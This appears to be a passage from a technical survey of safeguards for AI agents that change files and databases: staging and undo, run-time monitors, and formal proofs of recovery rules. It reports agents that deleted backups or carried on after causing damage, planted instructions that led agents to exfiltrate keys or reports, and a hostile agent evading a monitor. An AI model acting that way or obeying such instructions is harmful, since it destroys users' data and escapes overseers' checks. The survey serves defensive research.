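*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 damage reports, also presents YoloFS, a file system that sits between an agent and the real files. It stages every change, shows the agent a list of changed files after each command, and takes a snapshot after each operation. The agent can return to any snapshot without erasing the record of what it abandoned, so the user can still inspect the mistake. At the end, the user commits or discards the changes. YoloFS cannot undo a read that exposes a secret, so it checks permission before a read and asks the user if no rule covers the file.

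The team built 11 small tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed ten without noticing the danger and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the damage, including a configuration file overwritten by a setup script, but the changes stayed staged. The team counted these three as correctable by the user, though no real user reviewed them.

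On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS reduced approval requests from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, the same as Codex, with almost no change in the success rate. Reading and writing large files was at most 2% slower than on the plain file system. In a test based on Linux kernel development, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

These results apply better to coding than to database administration. YoloFS stages the file changes made by commands that run through it. PostgreSQL on db1 is already running outside it, so if the agent dropped a table, YoloFS would probably not stage that change.

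### Kairos: holding effects at the boundary

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, extend staging to network requests. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and a monitor outside it releases, refuses or defers each effect that crosses the boundary. A script that the agent wrote gets the same treatment as a direct tool call. Deferral works differently for three kinds of effect:

- The monitor applies a file change to a copy that only the agent can see.
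- It holds a request whose answer the agent does not need, and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- It must decide at once on a request whose real answer the agent needs.

The agent keeps working while the monitor gathers evidence. For example, a planted instruction may lead an agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves code. Such scripts are often legitimate, so the monitor defers the change. If the script then tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the request, and a reviewing model or person can discard the script.

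On AgentDojo, which tests agents against planted instructions, Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. It completed only 42.7% when the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, so much of the benefit comes from deferring.

Delaying an action's effect works less well when later steps depend on that effect. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, the agent under attack completed 37.1% of tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without protection. On another test, attackers who adapted their instructions to Kairos succeeded in 8.8% of cases.

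The team connected these benchmarks' simulated tools to Kairos through an adapter, so the benchmarks test the monitor's decisions but not the real boundary. In separate measurements, the real boundary delayed each file operation by about 1.9 milliseconds and each network request by about 1.2 milliseconds.

An administrative agent would gain less from deferral. It could not sensibly continue after a placeholder reply saying that db1 had restarted, because its next step depends on whether the database is actually running again. The monitor would therefore have to approve or reject the restart before it runs, as an ordinary confirmation gate does.

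### Tracking everything a task touches

One repair may change a file, a database and an outside service, each of which has to be undone differently. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes giving every task a transaction identifier that is passed to each system the task uses. The software coordinating the agents would record the task's footprint, meaning everything it read and wrote. To cancel the task, the software would restore a snapshot in systems that keep versions and run a compensating step in the others.

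The footprint also limits what the undo removes. Suppose one agent changes PostgreSQL's memory settings and another then fixes the archive command in the same file. If the memory change fails, restoring the whole file would also remove the fix to the archive command. With footprints, the software would undo only the failed task's writes and any work based on them.

The undo proposed by Mraz and colleagues would need outside systems to accept the identifier, keep changes tentative until someone confirms them, and declare whether each operation has an inverse. Few current systems do all this. Their experiments on four coding tasks showed that parallel agents overwrite one another's work, but did not test the proposed undo. They note that coding agents can fall back on Git, while incident response has no equivalent and its effects are often irreversible.

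### What undo cannot restore

Nobody can recall a message once someone has read it. The e-mail server's four-hour delay helped only because the final notice had not yet gone out. Brown and Patterson did not try to unsend e-mail. Similarly, an administrator can cancel a leaked key and issue a new one, but cannot retrieve data that someone copied with the old one.

If other people have changed the data since the mistake, restoring the old version destroys their work, while keeping the new version leaves part of the mistake in place. A compensating step can sometimes correct the mistake and keep their work, as in the airline example, but only if someone has worked out in advance how to reconcile the changes.

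Backups and snapshots are not a reliable way to recover if the agent can delete them, as the PocketOS agent did with a single request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent that deleted many files and then crashed, destroying the checkpoints it needed for recovery. The account that deletes files on db1 should therefore not have permission to delete backups or snapshots.

A rollback can also start a new outage. Suppose an agent damages a table on db1 and the damage spreads to db2. An engineer stops db1 to restore a snapshot, which takes two minutes. After db1 has been unresponsive for 30 seconds, Policy A makes db2 the live server, with the damaged table, and shuts db1 out during the restore. The engineer has to suspend Policy A before stopping db1 and remember to turn it back on after the restore.

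### Does good undo make confirmation unnecessary?

The case for relying on undo is that people judge results better than commands. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The commands in the YoloFS tasks looked routine, and some ran programs whose source code was unavailable, so even a careful approver had little information to judge them by. Codex asked for approval in all 11 tasks, but its requests did not reveal the damage. A list of deleted files, shown after the command has run, is much easier to judge.

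Undo helps only with reversible damage that someone notices in time. Of the 180 reports of harm with a known outcome in the YoloFS study, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully reverse. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

The 40% figure is partly due to poor undo features in current tools, since staging would have saved many of the deleted files. But 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the study were leaks of secrets, which no file system can reverse.

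A rough calculation shows where a request for approval still makes sense. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, c the share of harmful actions that the approver stops, D the harm that remains after an undo, and W the cost of waiting for an answer. Asking is worthwhile when:

p × c × D > W

If 1% of actions are harmful and the approver stops 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, asking for approval is worthwhile only when the loss remaining after undo (D) is more than about 735 times the loss from stopping to ask (W). If the reviewer stops 89%, as Anthropic's classifier did in the same test, D must be more than about 112 times W. Good undo makes D small for most file changes, so asking about each one wastes time. Deleting the only copy of a log can't be undone, so D is the full loss, and asking can be worthwhile even if approvers miss most mistakes.

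YoloFS and Kairos still require some confirmation. A YoloFS user decides whether to commit, and a person or model decides on the effects that Kairos defers. Both designs delay the decision until more evidence is available but the effect is not yet final. Users might commit a long list of changes as carelessly as they approve commands, and neither study tested this with real users. The decision still has to come before any action that takes effect immediately and cannot be undone.

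### Undo on db1 and db2

| Step | Way back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Install a new archive script | Put the saved old script back | Any logs lost because the new script falsely reported success |
| Delete the reserve file | Create it again once there is space | Nothing |
| Move old logs to another disk | Move them back | A possible failure if PostgreSQL needs them in the meantime |
| Delete unarchived logs | None | A gap that makes older backups impossible to bring up to date |
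| Restart db1 | None | Broken connections and unfinished transactions |
| Planned switch to db2 | Switch back | Two short interruptions |
| Forced failover to db2 | Switching back does not recover lost data | Transactions that db2 never received |
| Drop a table | Restore a backup up to the moment before | Changes made since, unless someone re-enters them |

The second server, db2, can't be relied on to undo the agent's mistakes, because it copies every change made on db1. If the agent drops a table on db1, the table normally disappears from db2 within seconds.

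Restoring a backup to the moment before the mistake resembles Brown and Patterson's rewind, but PostgreSQL's log records changes to the database's files, not what users asked for. Replaying the whole log would drop the table again, so the administrator must stop early and lose the later orders. The restore also needs the nine days of logs that Policy B would delete. If the agent deleted them, the administrator could not undo its other mistakes this way, so the owner should save those logs to the backup store before letting the agent change any data.

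## Proving properties of recovery rules before they run

A forced failover can lose transactions that no rollback restores, so the owner of db1 and db2 should find out before an incident whether the recovery rules can trigger one needlessly. A proof can cover every possible order of events, including those that tests miss. But it applies to a mathematical description, and its value depends on what engineers include in that description and which property they prove.

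For administrative agents, engineers can prove three kinds of property:

- The policy engine applies the policies as written.
- Every branch of an agent's plan obeys the policies.
- The policies and the system together never reach a bad state.

One property can hold while another fails. For example, an engine that applied Policies A and B exactly as written would keep switching the database between db1 and db2 forever.

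### Two ways to cover every case

A model checker is a program that explores a simplified description of a system, called the model, one state at a time. A state is a combination of facts, such as which server is live and whether its disk is full. The checker starts from an initial state, applies every rule that could act next, records each new state, and continues until it finds no more. If it reaches a bad state, it prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample. The main difficulty is the number of states, which can reach 2ⁿ for n yes-or-no facts, or about a million billion for 50 facts.

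A solver, which can also find conflicts between policies, can check a property without visiting the states one by one. Engineers often use it to prove by induction that the property holds at the start and that no single step can break it. For the second part, they ask the solver for a state where the property holds and a step that breaks it. If there is no such pair, and the property holds at the start, it holds after any number of steps.

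When a proof is too hard for a solver, a person or a language model can write it, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks each step.

### A response model of db1 and db2

A response model describes how recovery rules and the system react to each other. For db1 and db2, each state records six facts:

- the live server (db1, db2 or neither)
- whether the live server answers or is silent
- whether the other server is ready to take over or shut out
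- whether db1's disk is low or high, meaning above 95%
- whether db2's disk is low or high
- whether the archive works or is broken

This gives at most 3 × 2⁵ = 96 states. As before, Policy C blocks the deletion in Policy B, so Policy B only restarts the database. A restart takes longer than the 30 seconds after which Policy A acts. The model then has five transitions, each with a condition and a result:

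```
B      live server answers, its disk is high
         → live server silent
A      live server silent
         → shut it out; other server becomes live if ready,
           otherwise neither is live
JOIN   other server shut out
         → other server ready
FILL   archive broken, live server's disk low
         → disk high
DRAIN  archive works, live server's disk high
         → disk low
```

JOIN represents an engineer or script bringing the old server back. FILL represents the backlog of logs growing, and DRAIN represents PostgreSQL removing logs after archiving them. Policy A has no rule for when the other server is not ready. The model assumes the software shuts out the silent server before looking for a replacement. A run stops if neither server is live.

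Suppose db1 is live with a high disk, db2 is ready with a low one, and the archive is broken. The rules can reach only 13 states from there, few enough to work through by hand. This is one run:

| Step | Rule | Live server | Other server | db1's disk | db2's disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | db1, answers | Ready | High | Low |
| 1 | B | db1, silent | Ready | High | Low |
| 2 | A | db2, answers | Shut out | High | Low |
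| 3 | JOIN | db2, answers | Ready | High | Low |
| 4 | FILL | db2, answers | Ready | High | High |
| 5 | B | db2, silent | Ready | High | High |
| 6 | A | db1, answers | Shut out | High | High |
| 7 | JOIN | db1, answers | Ready | High | High |
| 8 | B | db1, silent | Ready | High | High |
| 9 | A | db2, answers | Shut out | High | High |
| 10 | JOIN | db2, answers | Ready | High | High |

The state after step 10 is the same as the state after step 4. What the rules can do next depends only on the state, so steps 5 to 10 can repeat forever.

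The model also contains a worse run of only five steps: B, A, FILL, B, A. If db2's disk fills before anyone brings db1 back, Policy B restarts db2 and Policy A shuts it out, leaving both servers out of service.

### One failover, then a call to a person

The owner can replace Policy A with two rules and add a count of failovers that only a person may reset:

```
A1  live server silent, other server ready, count is 0
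      → shut the live server out; other server becomes live;
        count becomes 1
A2  live server silent, and A1 does not apply
      → call a person; pause all automatic recovery
```

The new rules should have one safety property, which excludes a bad state, and one progress property, which requires a good outcome:

Safety: □ ¬(db1 shut out ∧ db2 shut out)

Progress: ◇ (recovered ∨ person called)

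The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The system has recovered when the archive works, the live server responds, and the live server's disk usage is low.

Safety follows by induction. One server is live at the start. Only A1 shuts a server out, and it makes the other one live in the same step, so at least one server is live after any number of steps.

The failover loop is gone too. A loop has to return every fact to an earlier value, and the count never falls by itself, so no loop can include a failover. A loop without a failover is also impossible, because every other change then goes in only one direction. The live server can go from answering to silent, the other server from shut out to ready, and the live server's disk from low to high if the archive is broken, or from high to low if it works.

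From the starting state above, every run now ends in a call after at most six steps: a restart, the failover, db1's return, db2's disk filling up, another restart and the call. If the archive works, every run ends in recovery or a call. Both results assume that a step that stays possible eventually happens. If db2 really fails after the first switch, the limit has the same drawback as a cool-down.

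The proof covers only the steps in the model, and the model has no step in which a restart finishes within 30 seconds. Adding that step creates a second loop, in which Policy B keeps restarting db1 and the limit on failovers never applies. Policy B therefore needs its own limit on restarts, and it must also call someone when it reaches that limit. If it stopped restarting db1 without calling anyone, the loop would disappear but the progress property would fail, because nobody would hear about the full disk.

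### Kivi and Anvil: checking controllers that share a cluster

*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) applied model checking to Kubernetes, where separate programs called controllers start, place and remove copies of a service. It modelled six controllers and events such as machine failures, then used the model checker SPIN to try every order in which the controllers could act and the events could occur.

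One of the cases tested with Kivi resembles the loop between db1 and db2. A scheduler placing ten copies on five machines treated an even spread as a preference, while another controller, the descheduler, treated it as a requirement, even though the settings made it impossible. The descheduler kept removing copies, a third controller kept replacing them, and the scheduler kept placing the replacements unevenly. Kivi reproduced this loop with only three machines and six copies.

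Kivi relies on such small examples, checking the smallest possible cluster first and enlarging it step by step. All eight recorded failures in the test appeared with at most three machines and six copies. Most checks took less than 100 seconds and all less than 25 minutes, while some checks without this method ran out of time on clusters of 50 machines or fewer. Kivi reported no failures in corrected versions of the eight cases, and it found two new faults in the descheduler's code. But some failures occur only in large clusters, so a clean result on small ones is good evidence but not proof.

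Kivi's model includes a clock, so it excludes runs where a controller acts faster than it really does. The model of db1 and db2 has no clock, so it doesn't distinguish a disk that takes days to fill from a restart that takes a minute. This can produce false alarms that an engineer has to rule out.

Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, proved a property of the controllers' actual code. They used Verus, a verification tool that relies on the solver Z3. For every desired state d of the cluster, they proved:

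□ (□ desire(d) ⇒ ◇□ match(d))

In words, if the owner stops changing the desired state, the controller eventually brings the cluster to that state and keeps it there. A controller that kept crashing forever could never do this, so the proof assumes that crashes and failed requests can happen any number of times but eventually stop.

The team built and verified controllers for ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and FluentBit. While attempting the ZooKeeper proof, they found that if the controller crashed partway through changing the number of servers, it could not continue after restarting. A widely used ZooKeeper controller had a similar bug. Testing with a tool called Sieve had missed it because it appears only with particular timing and workloads. Sieve had found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, according to *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022).

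The RabbitMQ proof failed at first because the controller could give services in two different clusters the same name and then keep switching the shared service back and forth between the two configurations. The official RabbitMQ controller had the same bug.

The first of these proofs took about two months of one person's time and the others about two weeks each, with 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof for every line of code. Functional tests still found one more bug in the verified ZooKeeper controller. The owner of two database servers would do better to start with a model checker, since the whole model fits on a page.

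### Engines with proved rules

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, wrote a policy engine in Lean and proved four theorems about it:

- If a rule denies an action, adding more rules cannot allow it.
- No rule can override a policy that the owner has marked as required.
- The order of the rules does not affect the verdict.
- A denied action leaves the engine's security records unchanged.

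These theorems hold for every policy written in Tether's language. They rule out the errors that rule order and priority numbers caused in the earlier db1 example, although any matching rule that denies an action could still block a useful repair. For one policy with 24 rules, the team also proved seven properties that hold for runs of any length. One is that an agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading untrusted data. A language model helped write these proofs, and Lean checked them.

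Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records the command's requests to the kernel. It translates these requests into 11 types of abstract action, such as read, copy, delete and upload, and applies the command's changes to the real system only if the policy allows every action.

In a replay of recorded agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. This comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model, and Tether can't model background processes or database queries. It can block them completely by refusing connections to PostgreSQL and changes to PostgreSQL's files, but an agent could then do little for db1. Tracing slowed the experiments considerably.

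Agenra's core is written in Lean as well. Shivakumar and colleagues proved that every protected call uses up an approval issued earlier for exactly that operation and those arguments. No approval covers two calls, even if the first fails. The proof assumes calls arrive one at a time, so it does not cover two executors racing to use the same approval, a case that Wu and colleagues tested.

Another theorem covers policy changes. If every use of an old permission has a matching use under the new policy, and the remaining quotas still correspond after each use, then the new policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed, whatever its length. This protects legitimate work but does not guarantee that the new policy is safe. For example, raising the quota for sending a report from one to two keeps every old task working but also permits a second send.

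The proofs cover the functions that Agenra runs, but not the Python code that translates policies and calls the tools. Workflows of three to five calls took 1.67 to 2.01 times as long with Agenra as with a version written in Python, adding at most about 1.5 milliseconds. In one trial, planted instructions led a Qwen model to send a private report in 15 of 20 runs. With Agenra, the model never sent the report, but a simple guard written by hand worked equally well.

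Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, check a policy with Z3 before putting it into use. ActGov describes each proposed action with a fixed set of records, each of which has a few possible values. One records whether an argument came from the user or from outside text. The solver looks for records r and a verdict v that satisfy:

possible(r) ∧ policy(r, v) ∧ ¬safe(r, v)

The solver looks for a case that obeys the policy but breaks a safety condition. If it finds one, a language model revises the policy. The policy goes into use only when no such case exists for any of the stated conditions.

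The solver finishes its work before run time, so it causes no delay then. On AgentDyn, ActGov reduced the attack success rate from 3.6–11.1% to at most 0.7%. The share of harmless tasks completed stayed the same for one model and fell by up to 16.7 percentage points for the others. The policies did not transfer well. An agent completed 10% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks with a policy developed for AgentDojo, compared with 60% with one developed for AgentDyn.

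### Checking an agent's plan

An engine judges actions one at a time, so it may block an agent halfway through a repair. In He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, the agent therefore writes a plan before it uses any tool. The plan consists of states and conditional steps, like the response model above. The verification tool Dafny then checks that:

- every call meets its tool's stated conditions
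- the plan cannot get stuck in a state with no next step
- every path through the plan obeys the policies

On db1, the agent could plan the four steps from the saga for repairing the archive. If one branch deleted the spare copies of the logs without first checking the backup store, Dafny could reject the plan before the agent changed anything. In an example from the paper, the verifier rejects a plan for cancelling an airline booking because no step checks whether any flight has already been flown.

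After each rejection, the model revises the plan, up to a fixed number of times. With ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no version passes, the agent uses the one that satisfied the most checks, and a monitor compares each call with the policies.

Soteria was tested with four models on 207 tasks involving airline customer service, shop customer service and work with files. No run broke a formal policy. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best other method. Soteria raised the cost per airline task from $0.32 without protection to $0.80.

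The test found no violations partly because the monitor enforces the same formal policies that the test uses to count them. While checking their results, He and colleagues found that they had encoded some policies incorrectly and left others out. They corrected these, but any remaining errors would affect both the monitor and the violation count.

### The gap between model and system

A recovery rule can be proved to satisfy its required properties and still do harm if those properties are badly chosen. If the owner of db1 had defined recovery as "the live server answers and its disk usage is low", without mentioning the archive, a rule that deleted the unarchived logs would satisfy both the safety and the progress property but make the backups useless.

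The model may also leave out something important. In the response model, a single copy of Policy A always identifies which server is silent. In practice, each server may run its own copy, and a network fault could then make the two servers shut each other down, as happened at GitHub in 2012. The safety proof would still be correct for the model, but it would not rule out this failure.

Engineers can look for such gaps by comparing the model with the real system. Liu and colleagues compared the order of actions in Kivi's counterexamples with the order in logs from a real Kubernetes cluster. The two orders matched completely in five of seven cases, and by 97.8% and 81.6% in the other two. The mismatch in the 81.6% case was partly due to a waiting period that the model lacked.

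False readings cause a different problem, because the rules then act on a state the system is not in. If db1's archive script falsely reported success, the system would appear to have recovered even though the only copies of some logs were gone. ActGov has a similar weakness. A language model fills in some of its records, and one wrong value can lead a proved policy to allow a harmful action.

Tether must translate kernel requests into abstract actions correctly, but its theorems do not cover this translation. Sistla and colleagues had a hostile agent try to get past it. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed gaps, including missed hard links (additional names for the same file).

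Finally, an agent may take an action that the model does not include. If an agent with a shell manually makes db2 the live server, the failover count stays at 0, so A1 can later perform a second failover. The proof that there is at most one failover no longer applies.

### Fixed actions and run-time monitoring

A fixed list of actions makes proof feasible because engineers can check each action once. With seven typed actions, a proof by induction has seven cases for the agent, plus one for each way the system can change by itself, however long the run is. Shell commands can't be listed this way because an agent can always write a new script. Tether reduces everything it observes to 11 actions to avoid this problem, but this loses detail. For example, it treats a search through all files as if the agent had read every secret the search opened.

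Even with a short list of actions, the time needed to explore every sequence grows quickly with sequence length. Agenra's search for a report task with six tools took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for sequences of up to eight. Induction avoids this growth, but engineers must repeat the proof whenever they add an action.

The list protects db1 only if the agent has no other way to act, and a plan protects it only if the agent follows the plan. In Soteria's tests on 50 airline tasks, checking plans in advance reduced violations only from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the monitor also checked each call, neither model committed any violations.

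A monitor can also show that the model is wrong. Soteria stops a run if a tool's result contradicts the tool's stated behaviour, because the proof relied on that behaviour. On db1, software could check the files in the backup store each time the archive job reports success. At the first mismatch, it should stop log removal, pause automatic recovery and call a person.

Tether cannot enforce a progress property, because a system that has not yet recovered might still recover later. The owner can solve this by setting a deadline, such as "call a person within ten minutes if the disk stays above 95%". If no call has been made by then, the monitor can make it.
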